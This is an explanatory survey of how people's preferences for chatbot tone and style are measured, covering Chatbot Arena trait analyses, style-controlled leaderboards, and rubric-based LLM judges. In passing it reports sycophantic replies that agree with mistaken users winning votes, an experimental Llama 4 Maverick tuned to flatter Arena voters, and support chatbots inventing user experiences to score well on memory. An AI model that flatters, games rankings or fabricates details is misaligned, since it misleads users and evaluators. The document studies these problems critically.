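Large preference datasets usually record only which reply somebody chose, whereas many experiments on manner ask raters about one quality at a time, such as warmth or pace. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for example, people type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking of models, but voters don't have to say whether they chose a reply for its facts, its friendliness or its bullet points. Researchers can infer some of these reasons by checking what the winning replies have in common.

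### From votes to traits

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to study which traits people prefer in chatbot replies. For each pair of replies that people have already compared, the judge marks which one shows a trait more, such as friendliness or confidence. It can mark both or neither if the trait doesn't distinguish them. The study repeats this for 40 traits, from emoji use to flattery, and then checks how often people chose the marked reply.

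They measure the match with Cohen's kappa. The judge sees the two replies in random order, so it should match the voters half the time by chance, and kappa is simply $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the share of marked pairs in which people chose the marked reply. A trait that rarely applies can't explain many votes, so Findeis and colleagues multiply kappa by the share of pairs in which the judge picked one reply:

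$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \frac{\text{pairs where the trait applies}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the judge finds one reply friendlier in 400 of them. People chose the friendlier reply in 240 of those pairs and the other reply in 160. Then $p_o$ is 0.6, kappa is 0.2, and the strength is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. A quicker way to calculate this is $(240 - 160)/1000$. A strength of 0.08 means that, in every 100 pairs, the friendlier reply wins eight more times than it loses. A negative strength means people tended to choose the less friendly reply.

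The table shows some results for 10,000 English conversations on Chatbot Arena from the summer of 2024. The win rates follow from the kappas in the paper.

| The reply... | Pairs where the trait applies | Win rate in those pairs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
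| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 18% | 59% | 0.03 |
| has a friendlier tone | 36% | 53% | 0.02 |
| agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 5% | 65% | 0.02 |
| acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |

These preferences are modest. Voters chose the shorter reply in about 42% of pairs, and the data can't show whether some people always like short replies or most people sometimes do. But training can amplify a modest preference, so a chatbot trained on these votes would tend to write long replies for everyone, including people who dislike them.

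A trait can also matter but have low strength because it is rare. Replies that agree with a user who is wrong have a strength of only 0.02 because the judge rarely found one, but they won almost two-thirds of the time when it did. Such replies won only about 32% of the time in MultiPref, where hired raters compared replies to prompts from existing collections. They won about 46% of the time in PRISM, even though its users also judged replies to their own prompts. The datasets contain different prompts and models, which may explain the difference, so these results don't establish that people like agreement more when they are the ones being agreed with.

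### Different tasks and different raters

How much voters prefer long replies depends on what they want written. In the first version of their paper, Findeis and colleagues split the Arena votes by writing task.

| Strength of... | Professional emails | Résumés and cover letters | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

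The preference for shorter emails makes sense, since few people want to send or receive long ones. The preference for less formal emails is more surprising, though chatbots may write more stiffly than people do at work. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and its current version omits the comparison, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, still uses the comparison to warn that the same people may reward different traits in different contexts.

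Preferences for tone also differ between datasets.

| Strength of... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Politeness | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Raters rewarded politeness fairly clearly in PRISM but gave it almost no reward in the Arena votes. PRISM's conversations concentrate on controversial topics, where a polite and formal answer may seem safer. The prompts, models and raters all differ between the two datasets, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

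MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison of raters because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair. Findeis and colleagues split each human group's judgements into two sets. The strength score for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for experts, 0.37 in both sets for non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Experts chose the longer reply roughly 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%.

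Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may rely on simpler rules of thumb. That's plausible, but the experts' preferences were about 6 to 16% weaker than the non-experts' on all five of the traits that varied most between raters. This could be because the experts paid more attention to something else, such as accuracy, or because they were less consistent. We can't tell these explanations apart from the strengths alone.

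### What the judge can and can't detect

All these results depend on how an LLM judge labels traits such as confidence and friendliness. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling 101 Arena comparisons for ten traits without seeing its answers. When they and the judge both marked a trait as applicable, they picked the same reply 88% of the time on average. Agreement was 95% for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness, which casts some doubt on the result about replies that agree with a mistaken user.

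The two authors also had trouble agreeing on some traits. They agreed on which reply was more confident 67% of the time (a kappa of 0.40), and their kappa on whether politeness was relevant to a pair was 0.09. They knew the project well, so outside raters might agree even less.

The strength formula can also describe a model's manner if the model's reply is used in place of the voters' choice. Findeis and colleagues used it this way to compare newer models with GPT-4o, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and then with Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the judge had a large effect on the scores for some traits. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 for bold and italic text with both judges. For politeness, it scored 0.47 with the Gemini judge and −0.22 with the Claude judge, so the judges disagreed about whether it was more or less polite than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 Chat scored 0.03 for casual language with one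 judge and 0.63 with the other.

Kumar's experts also tended to agree more on visible acts than on inferred qualities. The findings about structure and length are therefore fairly reliable, but the figures for politeness in Arena or PRISM might change considerably with a different judge.

Even a perfect judge would find only correlations. Long replies tend to contain more examples and better formatting, and the judge tended to mark them as more factually correct, so a voter who chose the longer reply may have wanted any of these. To find out whether length itself wins votes, researchers would have to change a reply's length while keeping its content the same.

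### Human-like tone and status

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, avoid the need for a judge's opinion by measuring tone with probabilities. Their measure of human-like tone, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, to compare how likely a text $s$ is after different introductions:

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said } s\text{"}) + P(\text{"She said } s\text{"})}{P(\text{"It said } s\text{"})}.$$

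"Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do, while a piece of code gets a negative score. Cheng and colleagues use only the first 300 characters of each text and average 100 calculations. They also measure other social impressions, which they call SocioT, by changing the phrases that introduce the text.

| Quality | Introductions that raise the score | Introductions that lower it | Correlation with HumT |
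|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness | My friend, partner, husband, wife (and similar) said | The stranger said | 0.87 |
| Warmth | The friend, lover, mentor, idol said | The stranger, enemy, examiner, dictator said | 0.45 |
| Status | He commanded, proclaimed, demanded | He pleaded, mentioned, asked | −0.80 |

Human-like replies tended to sound close, warm, low in status and feminine. Cheng and colleagues measured how feminine replies sounded by comparing "She said" with "He said", and found a correlation of 0.47 with human-likeness. They worry that chatbots that sound both feminine and subservient reinforce a stereotype.

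To validate the scores, four students who knew the project labelled model replies and web texts, for example as warm or cold. They agreed well on human-like tone and closeness, with kappas above 0.6. On status, agreement was moderate for model replies and only fair for web texts. Texts that most of the students labelled as having a quality scored significantly higher on it than the other texts. This is encouraging, but many individual replies could still have wrong scores even though the averages differ significantly.

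Few other studies of chatbot preferences measure status. The choice of verbs fits the circumplex sense of "status", since people command those of lower status and plead with those of higher status. But GPT-2 receives only the reply, not the message it answers, so the same sentence would get the same score in any conversation. "Transfer the difference today" could be bossy to a nervous beginner but exactly what an impatient accountant asked for.

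Grammar probably affects the score too. In the texts that Cheng and colleagues analysed, question marks, the word "I" and auxiliary verbs were associated with low status, while long sentences and analytical language were associated with high status. The gentle reply about the rent asks how much the user is short, and a question is more likely after "he asked" than after "he commanded". The reply might therefore score as deferential, though most people would probably say that the chatbot was speaking as an equal.

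The same features affect HumT in the opposite direction: "I" and auxiliary verbs raise it, and long sentences and analytical language lower it. Some of the −0.80 correlation may therefore arise because both scores depend on the same features. Users' ratings of a chatbot's status would show whether its link with human-like tone holds for people as well as for GPT-2.

Cheng and colleagues then compared winning and losing replies in five preference datasets. The winners were less human-like in all five, by 4% in PRISM and by 1 or 2% in the others. PRISM's winning replies also scored 5% higher on status and 6% lower on closeness. Greetings were a possible exception, with winning replies 3% more human-like, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers found no significant differences by users' race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

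A reply that opens with "Happy to help!" uses some of its first 300 characters on a pleasantry, so a user who prefers the other reply may just want the answer sooner. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human-like and asked crowdworkers to compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The less human-like model won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some crowdworkers liked the original for being friendly and personable, while others found it too friendly. One disliked the AI implying that it was sorry.

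Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM and found that people favoured friendlier and more empathetic replies as well as more formal ones. Many of PRISM's users seem to have wanted replies that were both friendly and formal, as a hotel receptionist can be. SocioT scored the winning replies as 1% less warm, perhaps because it measures warmth partly by how much a text sounds like a friend or lover speaking.

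### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the same formula as a reward model, except that each chatbot has one score for all its replies. If chatbot A has the score $\beta_A$ and chatbot B has $\beta_B$, A should win with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. A chatbot can therefore rise in the ranking because its replies are better informed or because voters like how they are written.

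In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to this formula. In the simplest version, which only considers length,

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

$\gamma$ measures how much voters reward length, and it is estimated together with the models' scores. Because the length difference is divided by the total length, 20 extra words matter more in a short reply than in a long one. Suppose two models are equally good, $\gamma$ is 1, and A always writes twice as much as B. Then $z$ is 1/3 and A wins about 58% of the time. The original formula would count this advantage as quality and score A 0.33 points higher, while the corrected one would count it as an effect of length and give the models equal scores.

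Li and colleagues also corrected for headings, bold text and lists. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Findeis and colleagues found that structure was rewarded slightly more than length, but they looked at each trait separately, and well-structured replies are often long. Li and colleagues estimated the effects together, which separates them better.

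Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method in 2025 to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. That would also explain why the more offensive reply won in 87% of the 70 pairs where the trait applied in the data Findeis and colleagues studied.

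Correcting for tone, emojis and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, but the experimental version was the one that competed on Chatbot Arena around that time, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. Arena later published replies from the experimental version. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of replies.

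| Trait | Strength in the Arena version, relative to the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier | 0.92 |
| More empathetic | 0.84 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means the judge found the Arena version more enthusiastic on at least 95% of the prompts. People who chose the model for its ranking would have got one with a very different manner.

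Making a model so effusive could still win votes, even though enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 in the earlier Arena votes. The strength was low because only 18% of pairs differed in enthusiasm. If a developer made every reply enthusiastic, nearly all of the model's pairs would differ. If voters still chose the more enthusiastic reply 59% of the time, the strength would rise to about 0.17, the same as for structure. This is probably an upper estimate, because voters might tire of the enthusiasm or dislike it in answers about code.

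It is also hard to correct the score of a model that is nearly always enthusiastic. There are too few calm replies from the model to measure how it would do with a calmer tone, so the correction depends on the assumption that enthusiasm wins it as many votes as it wins other models. It is believable that Maverick should rank lower after correction, but its exact rank is less certain than that of a model whose tone varies.

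### Bias or taste

Some people regard these preferences as errors. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers and so has an interest in the matter, describes an Arena vote in which a correct reply lost to one claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI says the winner looked more confident, and argues that unpaid voters have no reason to check facts.

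Others think manner is part of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people care about how a model says things as well as what it says, and that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. If a long reply is better because it explains its reasoning, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, although most users would reasonably prefer faster replies.

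The results for writing tasks support the idea that voters have sensible tastes. If they had simply mistaken length for quality, they would have favoured long emails as well as long songs, but they didn't.

It may help to ask whether voters would make the same choice after learning more. Someone who voted for an answer that recommended the wrong cake pan would presumably change their mind once the batter overflowed, so that vote was a mistake. But a voter who finds headings easier to scan would still want them after checking every fact. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from votes alone, though they could show voters a fact-check and let them vote again.

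In the Arena data, the judge's marks for confidence and factual correctness tended to go together, so a voter in a hurry may have had good reason to trust the more confident reply. That habit becomes a bias once developers respond to it by training models to sound confident whether or not they are right.

Replying to critics of how companies test models on its site, LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any substantial gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. That holds for a gain from compliments and bold text only if pleasing the voter counts as an improvement. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Defines "Best"?* that leaderboards reflect their designers' priorities, and that a single score hides how models differ across types of prompt.

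Different readers may therefore need different rankings. The style-controlled ranking is probably more useful to people who plan to tell the model how long and formal its answers should be. Those who will use the model as it comes will get its default style, so a ranking that ignores that style leaves out part of what they want to know.

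## How rubric scores compare with human judgements of tone

Unlike a vote on Chatbot Arena, a rubric score shows which qualities earned a reply its points. But a reply gets no points for a quality the rubric doesn't list, even if it matters a lot to the user.

### How a rubric turns a reply into a number

An LLM judge goes through the items and gives the reply a mark $s_i$ for each one. The mark is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no item and can fall in between for a graded one. Each item also has a weight $w_i$, which reflects how important the rubric's writer thinks it is. A common way to combine the marks is to add them up by weight and divide by the highest possible total:

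$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In an invented example, a user tells three chatbots that their father died on Sunday and that they keep picking up the phone to call him. The rubric for the replies has three yes-or-no items.

- Natural: "I'm so sorry. Of course you reach for the phone, he's been on the other end of it your whole life. What would you have told him today? You could write it down for him, or tell me."
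- Mechanical: "I am sorry for the loss of your father. Grief is a natural process. How are you feeling at this time? A recommended next step is to contact a bereavement service."
- Short: "Oh, I'm so sorry. And then you have to remember all over again."

| Item | Weight | Natural | Mechanical | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the loss | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks a question | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
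| Offers a next step | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The natural and mechanical replies have the same mark on every item, so no choice of weights would separate their scores. Many people would find the mechanical reply the coldest of the three, but it scores twice as much as the short one. Others might prefer it because it points to practical help, and the rubric can't measure either reaction.

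Graded marks would lower the mechanical reply's score, but they would also require the judgement of tone that the rubric was supposed to replace. To give the reply half marks for acknowledging the loss, which would reduce its score to 0.75, the judge has to decide what makes one acknowledgement half as good as another. A more specific item, such as "refers to something the user wrote", would also lower this reply's score, but a reply that added "I understand that you keep picking up the phone" would still pass.

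The remaining option is to add "sounds natural" as an item. This puts a holistic judgement inside a checklist, and it is only useful if raters agree on it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays with a writing rubric. They agreed more closely on the total than on how natural the Korean phrasing was or on two items about creativity. This shows that a reliable total can hide an unreliable item. It doesn't prove that naturalness is unusually hard to judge, because a total is usually more reliable than its parts, as averaging reduces noise. All three readers gave the student essays lower average totals than the essays from each of four language models, by between 9 and 31 points.

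The weighted sum also treats each item as a separate contribution. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites work showing that this is often wrong, because some items matter only once a reply has met others. For example, asking the grieving user a question does little good if the chatbot has ignored the death. Items can also conflict. A considerate person might ask what the user would have told their father and then wait for the answer, but this rubric rewards a reply for asking the question and offering the next step together. If every reply has to pass every item, each one has to include more, and the conversation's pacing becomes more like that of the lecture about the rent.

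### Qualities that belong to the whole reply

The education researcher Royce Sadler made a similar argument about student work in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). A marker may find that an essay does well on the listed criteria but is mediocre as a whole, or that an excellent essay does badly on them. Markers also notice unlisted qualities that matter in a particular essay. Lengthening the list helps only partly, because work can be good in ways its assessors did not foresee.

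Three yes-or-no items allow only $2^3 = 8$ patterns of marks, and all replies with the same pattern get the same score. If the quality that users care about varies only among replies with the same pattern, the score has no correlation with it. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the score doesn't correlate with. The proof doesn't show that people's actual taste in replies is one of those standards. In practice, the problem is probably worst among good replies. Most current chatbots would pass all three items about the bereaved user, so nearly all of their replies would get the same score.

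*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) describes a system assigned the character of a recluse who was building a robot double of himself. In the middle of a conversation about working as an electrician, the system said that it was a recluse and built robots. The line would pass a rubric item such as "reflects the assigned personality", but it made no sense at that point in the conversation. Two people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, and two language models also rated the overall quality of replies in 20 dialogues, and their judgements were closely aligned. So LLM judges can sometimes rate overall quality much as people do.

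In comparative judgement, assessors see two pieces of work at a time and decide which is better, without a list of criteria. A statistical model like the one behind reward models then turns their decisions into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the groundwork for the method in 1927. Chen and colleagues cite evidence for it from JudgmentBench, a benchmark of expert legal tasks. Rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the ranking of the answers by quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparisons. A legal argument, like a message of sympathy, may be hard to divide into parts, but whether the gap is as large for tone would need to be tested.

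*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats a common view that comparisons often produce higher agreement than absolute scores because they are simpler to make. The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Comparisons worked well for Deas and McKeown, but less well than scores for Finch and colleagues.

The best defence of criteria is that people can dispute the judgements based on them. Anyone can check a judge's claim that the short reply failed to ask a question, but there is little to check when a rater just prefers the mechanical reply. A developer can also write a criterion to penalise something that raters comparing replies would probably miss or even like, such as a chatbot endorsing one side of a quarrel.

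### Judging the same material both ways

The clearest test of these arguments would have the same raters judge the same replies first as a whole and then item by item. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) comes close, using holistic and analytic ratings from both people and LLM judges. It combines the analytic ratings by Pareto dominance instead of adding them up. Under this rule, one reply beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so the natural and mechanical replies would tie.

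The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. It gives three sets of results.

| Comparison | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging as a whole, LLM judge using criteria (highest tau) | 0.401 | 0.682 | 0.644 |
| LLM judge judging as a whole, people using criteria (lowest tau) | 0.539 | 0.688 | 0.645 |

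In the first set, the best match between people's overall impressions and the judge's criteria was clearly worse than the worst match between the judge's overall impressions and people's criteria. In the other two sets, the difference was negligible. Developers would normally use the weaker arrangement, in which an LLM judge applies the criteria and the developers check its scores against people's overall preferences. The paper attributes some of the loss to the Pareto rule. It also suggests that the judge's continuous scale produced fewer ties than the people's scale. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using criteria.

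Essay marking provides a less direct comparison. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), language models agreed best with human markers on a collection of essays that had a single overall score. On another collection, where the models had to score six qualities at once, the best weighted kappa was 0.321. The two collections contained different essays, so some of this gap may not be due to the type of rubric. A detailed description helped the models give an overall score, but a few keywords usually worked better when they scored separate qualities. A developer who writes longer definitions for every rubric item may therefore make a judge less accurate.

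### Vague items and missing anchors

The question "Is the reply warm?" is as vague in a rubric as in a questionnaire, and an LLM judge will score the reply even if the rubric doesn't define "warm". One study that Chen and colleagues review found that small changes in a rubric's wording systematically changed judges' verdicts.

According to the same survey, rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. In a benchmark of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing them with human-written rubrics improved judges' accuracy by about 27% on average. In another test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric but fell to 42.9% with carelessly generated ones. Expert-written rubrics take a lot of labour, though. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, needed 262 physicians.

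An anchor describes what earns a particular mark. Without one, even a yes-or-no item leaves the judge to decide how much is enough, such as whether "there are people you could talk to" counts as offering a grieving user a next step. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with experts on 100 samples of research plans, with three experts per sample. When the experts marked an item as failed, the judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time. But the judges were stricter overall, and the paper suggests that they treated partly met items differently from the experts. On the overall preference between two plans, the best judge matched the experts' majority in 75.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44.

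Items that don't predict what the developer cares about also do harm. Chen and colleagues describe a study that checked a rubric against actual sales conversions, in which some criteria correlated strongly with the outcome and others hardly at all. Suppose that the useful items add up to $A$ and that the useless ones add up to $B$, which is unrelated to both $A$ and the outcome $Y$. Then

$$\text{corr}(A+B,\,Y) = \frac{\text{corr}(A,\,Y)}{\sqrt{1 + \text{var}(B)/\text{var}(A)}}.$$

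If the two parts vary equally, a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.42. Raters might agree perfectly on every useless item, so a reliability test would not detect this drop.

### When almost every reply gets full marks

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on emotional support for simulated users whose conversations ran over months. GPT-4o rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 on memory, personalisation and emotional support. The researchers checked these ratings against human ratings of 30 dialogue examples, using two versions of a chatbot built on Mistral-24B.

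| | Given the full history | Retrieving relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between judge and people | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Exactly the same score | 70% | 86.7% |
| Average difference in score | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Kappa was much lower for the retrieval version, even though the judge and the people gave the same score more often on that version. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since nearly all the human ratings of the retrieval version were at the top of the scale. Kappa was low for the mostly warm replies for the same reason.

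When almost all ratings are 5s, a single dialogue can change kappa a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge and a person rate 30 dialogues, and both give a 5 to 25 of them and a 4 to one. On the other four, the person gives a 5 and the judge a 4 twice, the person gives a 4 and the judge a 5 once, and the person gives a 5 and the judge a 3 once. Exact agreement is 86.7% and the average difference is 0.17, as in the study. With squared weights, kappa is 0.16. If one of the shared 5s is replaced by a shared 1, exact agreement and the average difference stay the same, but kappa rises to 0.81. The fall from 0.57 to 0.19 therefore doesn't show that the judge was worse at rating the second version. The 86.7% agreement doesn't show that the judge was good either, because one that gave everything a 5 might have agreed with the person about as often.

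In the main experiment, GPT-4o gave a chatbot built on GPT-4o the maximum average of 5.00 for memory, personalisation and emotional support whenever the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. A developer could not use these scores to detect improvement in a later version, because no version could score higher. GPT-4o may also have favoured its own style. The Mistral chatbot with retrieval averaged 4.90 on each of the three qualities, which could be a halo effect, although a ceiling alone would also push the averages together.

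In the condensed version of the judge's prompt, generic or templated replies can score no more than 3 for personalisation. This limit is clearer than the instruction that cold replies "lower the score" for emotional support, which doesn't specify by how much. But chatbots without access to earlier conversations could still do fairly well. One built on GPT-3.5 averaged 3.79 for personalisation and 2.95 for memory, compared with 3.32 and 1.84 for one built on GPT-4o. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute such high memory scores largely to chatbots inventing plausible experiences for the user. A real user would immediately recognise that a sister or job interview was made up, but the judge apparently often accepted such details as personal touches.

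### Whether a style suits a described user

People who try out a chatbot often judge things that standard tests leave out. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call this vibe-testing in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of the 51 volunteers they surveyed, nearly all with a technical background, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The researchers then built an automatic version of vibe-testing that rewrites programming tasks the way a described user might put them and has LLM judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. The judges' criteria include whether the tone and style fit the user.

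Six graduate students checked the judges on 32 pairs of answers, some to the original programming tasks and others to the personalised versions. The students judged on behalf of either a novice who likes detailed explanations or an advanced developer who likes concise, technical answers. For each quality, they chose one answer or a tie. The kappas for tone and style were as follows.

| | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Personalised prompts, ties excluded |
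|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges with each other | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| People with each other | 0.94 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| LLM judges with people | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

On personalised prompts, the students disagreed about tone with each other as well as with the LLM judges, so there was no human standard for the judges to match. The figures for these prompts therefore don't show that the judges share a standard of tone that people reject. On the original prompts, tone had the highest agreement of all seven qualities.

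The sample is too small to support either conclusion firmly. The personalised results seem to rest on ten pairs of answers. The 15 possible pairings of students had only 24 shared items, or 1.6 per pairing, and 15 of the 24 presumably came from a single pair of answers that everyone rated. A kappa based on one or two items means very little. The 0.12 between judges and students is an average of kappas based on about four items each, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The high figure of 0.94 has the same weakness, since it comes from 35 shared items, or between two and three per pairing.

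Ties explain some of the disagreement. On personalised prompts, judges and students agreed on tone 47% of the time with ties included and 78% with ties excluded. Kappa rose only from 0.12 to 0.22, which can happen when one answer wins so often that chance agreement is high.

The judges' agreement with each other is also somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded items on which too few judges agreed about the overall winner. On the personalised items that remained, the three judges agreed on the winner every time. Shared habits may well have raised their agreement too. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic marking, also found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human markers did. It recommends checking the models against people for each task and criterion before use.

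The students described the work as exhausting. Personalised prompts produced longer answers, and several students admitted they sometimes skimmed long ones and relied on rules of thumb. They also found it hard to tell whether an answer met technical requests they didn't fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues treat the personalised results as inconclusive and acknowledge that the judges may be biased.

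The rest of the experiment depends on the judges, but it shows how much a score can change with the way a user asks. When judged on behalf of a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time on the original prompts, but 77% of the time on prompts written in the beginner's voice. Adding a word or so, such as "simple", raised the 3% to 16%. GPT-5.1 often gave concise solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to write like a tutor, so on the original prompts the model whose default suited the user had the advantage. A rubric score for tone on standard prompts may likewise measure a model's default style more than its ability to adapt.

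The weights made less difference than the prompts. When Itzhak and colleagues weighted all the qualities equally instead of using each user's own weights, GPT-5.1's win rates changed by at most 8 percentage points. Win rates changed by up to 15 points in a comparison of two Qwen models, which were more evenly matched.

### Scoring respectful tone

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had raters assess a chatbot's manner rather than how well it suited a user. A language model played users who became increasingly defensive about something ethically doubtful, such as shoplifting. GPT-4o scored five chatbots from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, empathy, ethical guidance, and how specific and engaging they were. Three trained annotators then scored 70 of the dialogues with the same instructions and rubric.

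The average of the three annotators had a reliability of 0.675 for respectful tone. Working backwards through the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of one annotator:

$$r = \frac{0.675}{3 - 2 \times 0.675} \approx 0.41.$$

Even trained people with a shared rubric agreed only moderately as individuals. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.537 with the annotators' average. To put that in context, we can again estimate how well an extra annotator would have done. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, the extra annotator's correlation with the average would be $\sqrt{r R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of the average.

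| Quality | Reliability of the three-person average | Expected correlation for a fourth annotator | Judge's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | 0.675 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Empathy | 0.720 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.688 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Specific and engaging | 0.716 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The judge did about as well on respectful tone as another trained person would have. It may have done better on empathy, where a single person's ratings are noisy, and it did worse on the other two. These estimates are rough because there were only 70 dialogues. The true correlation for tone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.69.

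The choice of chatbots probably raised the correlation. The judge's scores for individual replies averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 on respectful tone for four of the chatbots, but only 4.6 for the fifth, Cosmo-3B. Some of the correlation may come from recognising that Cosmo-3B was worse, which is much easier than ranking the other four.

Deng and colleagues suspect that length influenced the engagement scores. They think the long, repetitive replies from two of the chatbots looked detailed to the judge. Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o got the highest engagement score, 8.2, with the shortest replies apart from Cosmo-3B's, and one of the two long-winded chatbots scored lower than a model that wrote much less.

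Their examples are better evidence of what scores for single replies leave out. In one dialogue, the user argues that a theft doesn't matter because the shop has insurance. The chatbot answers "I cannot encourage illegal behavior", the user objects, and the chatbot repeats the same sentence. Each reply is civil, but the repetition makes the chatbot seem not to be listening. The judge also scored whole dialogues, which should reveal such failures. But for every chatbot and every quality, the average dialogue score was within 0.13 points of the average for individual replies. Perhaps the failures were too rare to move an average, or the judge in effect scored each dialogue by averaging its replies.

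The annotators' agreement with the judge doesn't show that either judged respect correctly. Both followed the same rubric, so any mistake in it could affect both, and there was no real user to ask.

### Describing a tone and preferring one

The gap between the two studies probably has more to do with long answers and a tiny sample than with the questions used. Students in the vibe-testing study answered the same question about fit on both kinds of prompt, but judges and students agreed at 0.75 on one kind and 0.12 on the other, so the question can't explain that drop. A question about fit should still produce less agreement than a question about respect, because people can agree that a reply is formal or respectful and disagree about whether they like it.

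The 0.12 and the 0.54 are also different kinds of measure. The 0.12 is an average kappa between a judge and one person, each choosing one of two answers or a tie. The 0.54 is a correlation with the average of three people's ratings. Against one annotator at a time, the correlation for respectful tone would probably be about 0.42, which would account for part of the apparent difference between the studies.

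Neither study measured people's own preferences. The students judged on behalf of someone else, using a written description of that person's tastes, and this may be why they agreed so well on the original prompts. If the description calls for brief, technical answers, a rater can choose a style mostly by length and vocabulary, which is closer to describing a reply than to liking it. Real users don't come with such a description, and many could not write an accurate one.

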